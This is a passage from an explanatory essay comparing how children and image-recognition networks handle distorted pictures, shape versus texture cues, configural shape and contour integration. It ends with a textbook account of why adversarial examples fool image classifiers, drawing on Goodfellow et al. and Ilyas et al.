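| Eight seconds | 10.6 million | 32.4 million | 222 times as many |
| Minute | 4.2 million | 13.0 million | 554 times as many |

The intervals are approximate, because Huber and colleagues got the last three rows by dividing the number of fixations by 3, 24 and 60. Sixty fixations take a young child only about 23 seconds, so the "minute" estimates are too high. One image a minute would give about 1.7 million images for the youngest group and make the gap with SWAG even larger.

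There are also two ways to count the images a network has seen. SWAG trained on 3.6 billion different pictures and went through them twice, for 7.2 billion presentations. ResNeXt went through 1.28 million different pictures 90 times, for 115 million presentations. Huber and colleagues suggest comparing the number of presentations with the two highest estimates for people, and the number of different pictures with the two lowest.

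Robustness here is average accuracy over the two stronger levels of each distortion. SWAG scored 66% and the 13- to 15-year-olds 64%. Even if every fixation counts as a new image, the teenagers had seen 779 million images, about a tenth of SWAG's 7.2 billion. ResNeXt had 115 million image presentations, which is between the two highest estimates for the youngest children, but it scored 15 percentage points lower than they did.

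The gap is smaller for BiT-M, which scored 51%, compared with 56% for the seven- to nine-year-olds. BiT-M had received 420 million image presentations and the children had made about 405 million fixations, so by this count it had learned almost as efficiently. If children see only one new image per second, BiT-M needed about three times as many images as they did. Its 14 million different pictures are close to the number a six- or seven-year-old would have seen at one every eight seconds. SWAG therefore needed vastly more images than children, but it is less clear that every fairly robust network does.

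SWAG matched the teenagers on average because its much better results with noise made up for much worse results with strong smearing, where it got 23% right and they got 53%. ResNeXt, which was trained on about one 2,800th as many pictures as SWAG, got 26%. Each network was tested on only 80 pictures at this level, so the difference between 23% and 26% means little. But there is no sign that SWAG's billions of extra training pictures helped with the strongest smearing.

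Huber and colleagues call the count a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and acknowledge that people and networks may be too different for it to be meaningful. A count of fixations would miss that children receive continuous input from several senses and choose where to look. It would also miss any extra training examples they may create by recombining memories in imagination and dreams.

The results therefore make it unlikely that people become robust simply by seeing an enormous number of images. Inborn inductive biases might explain their robustness, but so might better data or the replay of memories. The youngest participants already had at least four years of visual experience, and Huber and colleagues say that tests on infants would help to separate the contributions of evolution and experience.

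### Outlines shown for a tenth of a second

*Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, a 2024 conference paper by Ayzenberg and Lourenco, describes a test of 128 younger children, aged three to five, who were given less information. Each child saw the outline of an object for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a mask before and after, and chose between two answers. Some children saw complete outlines, some saw outlines with disturbed contours, and others saw outlines with parts missing.

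The four- and five-year-olds did better than chance with every kind of outline at every duration. The three-year-olds did better than chance at every duration only with complete outlines. With disturbed or incomplete outlines, they did so at just one of the longer durations. Beating chance is a low standard when there are only two answers, but the task was hard enough for adults that Ayzenberg expected young children to struggle with it, according to Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025).

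Ayzenberg and Lourenco trained a simple classifier on each network's features for ordinary photographs, such as those of aeroplanes and cars, then tested it on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier with between 5 and 300 photographs, and used the best result for each network. The networks rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds, and usually matched the three-year-olds only when those children saw the shortest displays or incomplete outlines.

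Recurrent versions of a network modelled on early visual cortex generally did better than one-way versions. Networks also generally did better when trained on a more varied collection, in which the researchers had changed the pictures' style. A recurrent network with 55 million weights, trained on 1.5 million pictures, did at least as well as ConvNeXt, which has 198 million weights and was trained on 14 million pictures. Architecture and the kind of training data can therefore partly make up for having less data.

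The full study, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (Ayzenberg, Sener and colleagues, 2025), compared the children with a wider range of models. Models with features borrowed from biology and models designed purely for performance both fell short of the children's level unless they had trained on more examples of objects than a child could experience. According to Temple University, some of these heavily trained models did better than the children.

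This agrees with Huber and colleagues' findings and extends them to three-year-olds and a different kind of picture. But the networks were tested on outlines after being trained largely on photographs. Preschool children have often spent a lot of time with picture books and crayons, so some of the children's advantage may come from experience with drawings.

### How networks became robust to distortion

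For several years, people easily beat networks at recognising distorted pictures. Geirhos and others concluded in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that this gap had essentially closed by 2021. Huber and colleagues' results broadly support that conclusion.

Larger training datasets seem to have been the main reason networks became more robust to distortion. Architecture makes some difference, since a vision transformer, a newer design, is more robust than an older convolutional network when both train on ImageNet. But convolutional networks also become robust when they train on much larger datasets. Among the networks Huber and colleagues tested, robustness was not clearly related to the number of weights.

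The number of presentations may matter more than the number of different pictures. BiT-M was about as robust as SWSL, although SWSL's collection was 67 times as large. Their presentation counts were much closer, at 420 million for BiT-M and 978 million for SWSL. Huber and colleagues suggest that repetition helps because training programs usually crop, recolour or otherwise alter a picture each time they use it. A small collection can then provide many different images, just as an infant sees many different views of a favourite cup.

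### Whether the training data contains the test

A network trained on billions of pictures from the web may do well with blurred photographs because its training pictures included blurred ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web pictures, for the corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test, and easily found similar blurred, noisy and foggy pictures. Blur is therefore no longer a distribution shift for a network trained on such a collection. Li and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and others that found a similar overlap for tests that change a picture's style.

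If networks succeed because their training data contains distorted pictures similar to the test pictures, there is less reason to think that scale alone gives human-like robustness. Children also see fog and blur, but they are unlikely to have seen many objects covered in salt-and-pepper noise. However, finding similar pictures in the training data doesn't establish how much of a network's accuracy depends on them.

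Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web:

- A mosaic replaces each small tile of the photograph with another picture of a similar colour.
- A "glitch" shifts strips of the picture and its colours sideways.
- Bent vertical lines replace the original contours and textures.
- Circles, stars and other geometric shapes cover parts of the picture.
- Patches from other pictures cover it like stickers.
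- A checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

They applied these distortions at five strengths to ImageNet's held-out photographs, in 16 broad categories. Two measurements supported their claim that the distortions were new. Compared with the pictures in the older test, these were harder for networks to recognise, and their features were further from those of the web collection.

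Nineteen people and 58 vision networks classified the pictures, and the researchers gave a smaller sample to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which process both text and images. The people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and could earn a bonus for doing well. The best networks and the best people performed about equally on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every network at the strongest level of vertical lines. The best network did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and checkerboards.

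This is good evidence that large networks are robust to more than the distortions in their training data. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, since Li and colleagues picked the best of many for each kind and strength of distortion. Many of the networks had also received extra training on ImageNet, so their training included the kind of photograph used in the test, though not the distortions. But most of the systems date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

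One large network got 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right, but only 45% of the mosaics and 25% of the pictures with stickers. After the researchers trained it on examples of all six distortions, it got 81% of the mosaics and 67% of the sticker pictures right. The distorted pictures therefore contained useful information that the network could not use before this training.

Networks that match people's accuracy may still recognise objects differently. To investigate this, researchers measure whether two observers make mistakes on the same pictures. If the observers are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of the pictures equal to

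$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If the actual share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, their *error consistency* is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Error consistency is 1 if two observers make mistakes on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, their error consistency is 0.5.

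On distorted pictures, Huber and colleagues found that children made many of the same mistakes as adults, while networks mostly made different ones. The average error consistency was 0.36 between people of different ages, but only 0.13 between people and networks. On their new distortions, Li and colleagues found an error consistency between 0 and 0.4 for people and networks, about the same range as for older networks. They think that the best networks use many cues, probably including the background. For example, a network might recognise a boat from the water still visible between the stickers.

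Networks have therefore become more accurate on distorted pictures without becoming more like people in how they recognise objects. Human-like biases might still be enough to make a network robust to distortion, which is the last step of the argument, but they don't seem to be necessary.

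## Shape, texture and the cues that learners prefer

The third step of the argument is that networks' biases lead them to cues that people do not use. Researchers have tested this mainly with an object's shape and its *texture* (the pattern that repeats across its surface, such as fur or brickwork). Networks trained on ImageNet depend on texture more than people do, but researchers disagree about how much more. The evidence is better that people use the overall arrangement of an object's parts and that many networks barely do.

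"Shape bias" has two meanings in this research. Psychologists usually mean the *naming shape bias*, children's tendency to extend a new object name to things of the same shape. Machine-learning researchers usually mean the *cue-conflict shape bias*, a score based on pictures that combine the shape of one familiar object with the texture of another. A learner could have one bias without the other, because the first concerns what a new word covers and the second concerns categories the learner already knows.

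### How children come to extend names by shape

Landau, Smith and Jones (1988), in *The importance of shape in early lexical learning*, showed people an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name, and asked which other objects had the same name. The other objects differed from the first in shape, size or texture. Two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all gave shape the most weight, and the preference grew stronger with age. Young children's preference was much weaker when the researchers didn't name the object and asked only which objects went together. Landau and colleagues concluded that the preference comes from learning language and not from perception in general.

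If so, teaching a child suitable names should produce the bias early. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Object name learning provides on-the-job training for attention*. Once a week for seven weeks, children of about 17 months played with pairs of unfamiliar objects while an experimenter named them, using only four names in total. The objects in each pair shared a name and a shape but differed in colour, size and material. Afterwards, the children extended other new names to other new objects by shape, which untrained children of the same age did not do. The trained children also learned more object names outside the laboratory.

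The experiment shows that experience can produce the bias, which fits Smith and Slone's view that the bias is learned. Very little experience may be enough, since experience with eight objects changed how these children generalised from a single new one. But the groups were small, and the experiment can't show that most children acquire the bias this way.

The children could learn this only because they could already see that two objects had the same shape. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022) tested infants of 6 to 12 months, who know few names, for this ability. The infants treated new objects as similar when the objects had the same *skeleton*, the set of lines that run through the middle of an object's parts, as in a stick figure. They did so even when the parts around the skeleton had a different form, and the skeleton predicted their responses better than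 the image-recognition networks in the study did.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco acknowledge that networks can also come to favour shape after training on labelled pictures, at least when the objects differ only in colour or texture. The infants had heard few labels, so they must have become sensitive to shape in another way. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because infants probably perceive shape well before they know many words, then learn from the words that shape is a good guide to which things share a name. Six months of looking at things may have helped the infants perceive shape, so the experiment doesn't establish that they were born with this ability.

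### Pictures of a cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people and networks on familiar categories, using pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. For example, a program adjusted a photograph of a cat until its local patterns resembled those in a picture of elephant skin, while keeping the layout of the cat. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks had recognised separately, so a network couldn't have ignored a texture simply because it was unfamiliar.

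Each person saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right answer. The researchers then computed

$$\text{cue-conflict shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that matched the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that matched the texture.

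People chose the shape over the texture 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks therefore chose the texture more often than the shape. AlexNet came closest to people, although it was the least accurate of the four on ordinary photographs.

The score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. If a network gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 match the shape, 500 match the texture and 200 match neither, its score is 300/800, or 0.375. Another network could match the shape on 30 pictures, the texture on 50 and neither on the other 920, and have the same score. This matters because, as Geirhos and colleagues report, a substantial fraction of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

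A network can also score higher without getting better at recognising shapes. If the first network became worse at recognising textures, so that only 200 answers matched the texture and 300 still matched the shape, its score would rise from 0.375 to 0.6.

Later networks have come much closer to the human score. In 2023, researchers at Google reported 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. That year, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported 99% for Imagen, a program that generates pictures from captions. They used it as a classifier by finding which category's name best helped it remove noise from a picture. A preference for texture is common among networks trained on ImageNet, but other networks lack it.

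It is less clear that the newer networks recognise shapes as people do. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks on a version of the pictures in which the misleading texture covered the object but not the background. The object's shape had not changed, but the networks' scores rose substantially. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the gain from training on pictures with repainted textures (described in a later section). The original score therefore depends partly on how much of the picture the texture fills.

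### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection about the background and adds two more. The first is that the texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of outline. Some of the original "textures" consisted of one object repeated many times, such as a wall of bottles, so a network that answered "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a small bottle. The second is that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

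Burgert and colleagues also distinguish the cue an observer prefers from the cue it needs. A network might choose texture when the cues conflict but still recognise most objects without it. To measure what observers need, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained.

The experiment showed 20 people 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories, for 200 milliseconds each. The participants chose the category from written names instead of icons. A program cut a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, or used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. A filter weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges, and converting the photograph to grey removed its colour.

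The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of the same observer's accuracy on the originals.

| | Nine tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
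| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Shuffling the small tiles reduced accuracy by far the most. It leaves each tile's surface pattern intact, so a network that recognised objects only by texture should have remained accurate. ResNet-50 with basic training kept just 28% of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline and parts such as an ear or a wheel.

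The result rules out the simplest version of the texture account, but the paper's title goes further than the experiment can support because the alterations were not equally strong. In tests with almost the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture by the researchers' measures, while shuffling 36 tiles left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relies heavily on texture might still do well when half of it remains. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters only reduce a cue, and that shuffling adds artificial edges, which may impair a network's performance for reasons other than the loss of shape.

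The basic ResNet-50 still depended more on texture than people did. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the network's by 20%. The network depended even more on local shape. The modern training method made it less dependent on both. This method keeps the same architecture but alters the training pictures in more varied ways and trains for longer.

When nine large tiles were shuffled, people lost only 3% of their accuracy, while the basic ResNet-50 lost 17%. People may still use the overall arrangement of an object's parts, but they don't need it to recognise a cat when a large tile shows its face. To test whether an observer can use the arrangement, researchers need pictures whose parts are uninformative or misleading.

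### The parts and their arrangement

In *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification by Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) retrained two ImageNet networks to tell circles from squares. They then showed the networks large squares made of small curved pieces and large circles made of small corners. The networks called the squares circles and the circles squares. When the training included shapes made of various pieces, so that the pieces no longer predicted the answer, the networks identified the global shape more often, but further tests found no sign that they were using the arrangement of the pieces.

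People and networks also differed in earlier experiments with silhouettes of familiar objects. When researchers disrupted a silhouette's global shape but kept its local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while networks gave the same labels as before. Small changes along the outline caused people no difficulty but severely reduced the networks' accuracy.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, disrupted animal silhouettes in a more controlled way, by cutting each one across the middle, flipping the lower half from left to right, and rejoining the halves. A bear altered this way keeps all the pieces of its outline, but its legs face the wrong way. The change made recognition harder for people but had little effect on the networks. Doshi and colleagues object that flipping does not change a symmetrical shape, and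 that a black silhouette may hide differences an observer would notice in a normal picture.

Their own test uses pairs of full pictures made from the same pieces. A picture-generating program produces 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. It does this by removing noise in small steps, and each step is a compromise between improving the wolf and improving the elephant. An observer who looks only at the separate pieces cannot tell the two pictures apart.

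Doshi and colleagues made 72 such pairs from nine animal categories. If a network $f$ sees pictures $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ with correct labels $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$, its *configural shape score* is

$$\mathrm{CSS}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right].$$

The bracket is 1 if both answers are correct and 0 otherwise. A network that answers "wolf" to both arrangements of the wolf-and-elephant pieces gets one picture right but scores 0 for the pair. Random guessing scores 1/81, about 1.2%. Unlike the cue-conflict score, this score can't rise just because a network becomes worse at recognising texture.

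The networks' scores varied widely. ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in 17% of the pairs. BagNets, convolutional networks restricted to small regions of the picture, scored between 1% and 6%, so the edges where two pieces meet aren't enough to solve the task. A standard vision transformer, trained on labelled pictures, scored 24%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same type that learned to match pictures with text, scored 78%, although the two are about equally accurate on ImageNet. The best networks approached the score of people who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds.

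Training on repainted pictures, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer all raise the cue-conflict shape bias, but they had little or no effect on this score. Across the networks, the two scores correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A network can therefore learn to ignore texture without learning how an object's parts fit together.

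The configural shape score also predicted accuracy on noisy pictures better than the cue-conflict score did, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.62. But the networks with high configural scores also tended to have much larger training collections, which could explain both results. The larger collections may also have helped with the anagrams because these are pictures in the style of paintings, which are common on the web and rarer in ImageNet.

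### Fragments, silhouettes and shadows

Other tests remove almost everything except the outline. People can recognise a drawing made of disconnected dashes because they join the dashes into a continuous edge, an ability psychologists call *contour integration*. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on fragmented black-and-white pictures of objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. Schrimpf (2024) reports that people did well above chance with very few fragments, and that their accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of fragments, so each doubling added about the same amount.

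*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), a fuller account of this work, reports that most of the networks barely exceeded chance. Only those trained on around five billion images began to approach human performance. The networks that, like people, did better with short lines than with dots in the same positions were also better at the task overall. This supports the idea that contour integration is useful for recognition and that a network can learn it from data, though it seems to need a very large amount.

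In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Kato, He and colleagues at New York University compared more than 200 networks with people. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and some became patches of texture with no outline. Others showed many small copies of an object filling the picture, which kept the object's internal details but removed its usual silhouette.

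The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. A source told ABC Color (*La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer objetos*, 2026) that no model had completely reproduced the human pattern of recognition. Networks trained on pictures with text were more like people overall, but dpa-AFX reports that they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the global shape or tested it alone.

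In a follow-up experiment, Kato and colleagues filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People named them easily, but most of the networks failed, calling cats and butterflies crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes. The networks had to choose from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which include all of these but not "a cat made of crosses", so "crossword puzzle" is not an absurd answer. The errors still show which cue determined the choice, and the results with plain black silhouettes, which contain no crosses, suggest that the networks also had difficulty with outlines.

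These results need not conflict with the near-human scores on the anagrams, because the two tasks require different abilities. An anagram of a wolf still has eyes, fur and legs, so a network can recognise each part but must also relate the parts to one another. A silhouette has no internal parts to relate. Some networks may have become good at combining recognisable parts while remaining poor at recognising a bare outline.

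An outline also leaves out the shading that shows whether a surface curves towards the viewer. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, asked whether earlier tests had made networks look worse by removing this shading. They rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 angles and covered each with textures from other categories, such as a butterfly's pattern on an elephant. One version of the images kept the shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another, while the other kept only the outline.

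The 125 students tested were much better than any of the networks at naming the shape in both versions. When the pictures had shading, the difference was smaller and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Tests that use flat, textured silhouettes therefore exaggerate the difference somewhat.

Shading helped people mainly when the object faced away or hid its distinctive features, such as an elephant seen from behind with its trunk hidden, whereas it helped networks most with ordinary views. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. This is plausible, but networks might also benefit little from shading in difficult views because they recognise too little of the object to begin with. People also had unlimited time to look at each picture in the viewpoint experiment.

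Most of the networks in the tests above learned from separate photographs, and networks can learn more about solid form from different training. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks trained on sequences of pictures from several viewpoints, together with information about the camera's movement. These networks matched people's accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception, which Bonnen and colleagues describe as a first. A crawling infant also sees objects from changing viewpoints and has information about her own movement.

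### How a network learns a shortcut

These networks had no built-in rule favoring texture over shape. A small calculation shows how training can produce that preference even when both cues predict the label perfectly.

Suppose that a network has to tell cats from elephants, and computes two numbers from each picture. The shape number $s$ is 1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's. The texture number $t$ is 3 for fur and −3 for elephant skin. The texture number is larger because the same pattern appears all over the animal, and a network that combines evidence from every part of the picture gets a strong signal from it. The network gives the probability of "cat" as

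$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=w_s s+w_t t,$$

where the weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ start at zero.

With the cross-entropy loss, one training step on a picture of a cat increases the weights by

$$\Delta w_s=\eta(1-p)s,\qquad \Delta w_t=\eta(1-p)t,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Since $t$ is three times $s$, the texture weight grows three times as fast. Pictures of elephants change the weights in the same direction and the same proportion.

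When $w_s$ reaches 0.46, $w_t$ is 1.38. For an ordinary cat, $z$ is then $0.46+3\times1.38=4.6$, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 99%. Shape contributes a tenth of $z$. For a cat with elephant skin, $z$ is $0.46-3\times1.38=-3.68$, and the probability of "cat" is 2.5%.

More training on the same pictures hardly helps. The size of each step depends on $1-p$, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, and texture remains a shortcut because none of those pictures makes relying on it a mistake.

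Exceptions in the data can correct this reliance on texture, but slowly. If one training picture in 20 had the wrong texture, the texture weight would still start to grow 2.7 times as fast as the shape weight. The network would then make confident mistakes on the exceptions, and training on those mistakes would gradually shift it towards shape. In this simple case, enough training would remove the reliance on texture, but stopping early would leave a network that depended on it.

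Networks can also classify many photographs in the larger ImageNet dataset from local features alone. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet restricted to regions of 9 by 9 pixels included the correct category among its five best guesses for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. That is high for a choice among 1,000 categories, given that the BagNet cannot relate one side of an object to the other. Ordinary training therefore does little to make a network learn overall shape.

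### Where the preferences come from

Training data and data augmentation seem to have the largest effect on whether a network prefers shape or texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture when the training images had conflicting shape and texture cues. The networks can therefore learn shape, but something about ordinary ImageNet training leads them to use texture instead.

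One cause of networks' preference for texture is random cropping, which training programs routinely apply to pictures. A severe crop labelled "elephant" may show only the animal's side, so the network has to use the skin instead of the outline. When Hermann and colleagues used gentler crops and added blur, noise and changes of colour, the resulting networks chose shape over texture in most pictures where the two conflicted. Changing the architecture or the training objective had smaller effects.

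The cues a network relies on also depend on the subject of its training pictures. Burgert and colleagues used the same basic method to train ResNet-50 on everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite and aerial pictures. It relied most on local shape for everyday photographs. For most of the medical collections it relied heavily on colour, which helps to distinguish stained tissue and skin conditions. For satellite and aerial pictures it relied much more on texture, probably because a field or a housing estate has a typical pattern but no typical outline. The architecture was always the same, so these differences came from the data.

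The training objective has a clearer effect on sensitivity to global arrangement. The standard vision transformer and SigLIP had similar architectures and similar accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP scored more than three times as high on the anagrams. DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, scored 61%, so category labels aren't necessary for learning how parts fit together. These networks also learned from different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

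Kayyam (2026) argues in the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias is rooted in architecture. On this view, convolutional networks that pass signals in one direction will remain biased towards texture however much data they get, and only networks that can relate distant parts of an image will recognise global shape. The anagram results give this some support. DINOv2 is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information between them, however far apart they are. Its score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues restricted patches in its middle layers to using only their nearest neighbours, but hardly changed when they blocked only the nearest neighbours.

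But the standard vision transformer had the same kind of long-range connections and still scored only 24%, so the connections are not enough. It is also unclear whether a convolutional network needs them. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* describes a test with AlexNet, which has no special mechanism for relating distant patches. The network had to detect a curved path of 12 aligned striped patches among 256, with the rest at random angles. It couldn't do this well after ordinary training on ImageNet, but it learned to after further training on the task. This suggests that the network's design allowed contour integration but that classifying photographs had not required it.

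## Why adversarial examples exist

A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant has used texture, a cue that people can also see. Adversarial examples are more puzzling, because people usually can't tell the altered picture from the original. If the argument is right that networks fail under attack because of the cues they prefer, those cues must include something less visible than texture.

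Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. They variously blame the arithmetic inside networks, faint patterns in the training photographs, the way networks store many features in few numbers, or the enormous range of pictures that a network assigns to each category. Inductive bias has the clearest role in the explanation based on faint patterns, which has good experimental support but doesn't account for every adversarial example.

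### Many small changes that add up

The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It begins with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the $n$ numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to picture $x$, the score becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\eta.$$

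Suppose the attacker can change each number by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. This raises the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon mn$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. To lower the score, the attacker does the reverse.

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, consists of 3,072 numbers. With $\epsilon=8/255$ and an average weight of 0.1, the attacker can move the score by about 9.6. If the score starts at 4.6, which corresponds to a 99% probability of "cat", the attack can lower it to −5.0 and the probability to 0.6% while changing each number by at most about 3% of its range.

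Random noise of the same size moves the score much less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1, randomly changing each input value by ±8/255 typically moves the score by only $0.1\times(8/255)\times\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.17. The attack moves it 55 times as far, so a classifier can cope well with noise and still fail under attack.

Neural networks aren't linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are nearly so, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. They tested this with an attack that takes a single step in the direction that increases the network's penalty most quickly:

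$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the penalty for a network with weights $\theta$ on a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The calculation treats the network as linear, so it should often fail if the network is far from linear. With a large $\epsilon$ of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the calculation made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits in a set. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but training on random noise of the same size left it at 86 to 90%.

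Linearity is only part of the explanation. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the direction each time, work better than single-step attacks, which suggests that curvature matters too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

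A linear classifier can also be very robust, even with thousands of inputs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) describes a classifier that distinguishes white pictures from black ones, where every input is close to 1 for a white picture and close to −1 for a black one. If all the weights are 0.1, a white picture scores about 307, so an attack that moves the score by 9.6 doesn't change the classification. The classifier is robust because the two categories differ greatly at every pixel. A linear classifier is fragile only when it relies on differences that are small at each pixel and add up over many.

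Under this explanation, adversarial examples result from inductive bias in the broad sense, since the preference for nearly linear rules comes from the architecture. But this doesn't explain why a network would rely on small differences when larger ones are available.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

According to Ilyas and colleagues, networks rely on small differences because those differences help them classify ordinary photographs correctly. Suppose that cat photographs contain a faint pattern that makes some numbers 0.01 higher and the rest 0.01 lower, and that dog photographs contain the reverse. Each number varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so nobody could see the pattern. But a classifier that adds up the evidence from all 3,072 numbers would get an average score of 30.7 for cats and −30.7 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 11.1,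 and would be right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each number by 8/255, or 0.031, can easily reverse the pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature $f$ as any rule that turns a picture into a number. With two categories, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

for some positive $\rho$, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it still does so after the most harmful allowed change to each picture:

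$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$. A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails the second test, like the faint pattern in the cat photographs. Ordinary training favours whatever predicts the label and does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature.

To test whether real photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10's training pictures in two ways. First, they tried to remove the non-robust features:

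1. They gave a network adversarial training, so that it would rely mainly on robust features.
2. For each training picture, they chose another training picture at random, whatever its category.
3. They gradually changed the second picture until the network's last layer produced nearly the same features for it as for the first picture.
4. They gave the altered picture the first picture's label.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks.

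Other patterns in the randomly chosen picture have no consistent relation to its new label, so the new network can't use them to predict the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10's original test pictures that each network classified correctly. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's numbers. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by about 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

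| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Pictures rebuilt from a robust network, ordinary training | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

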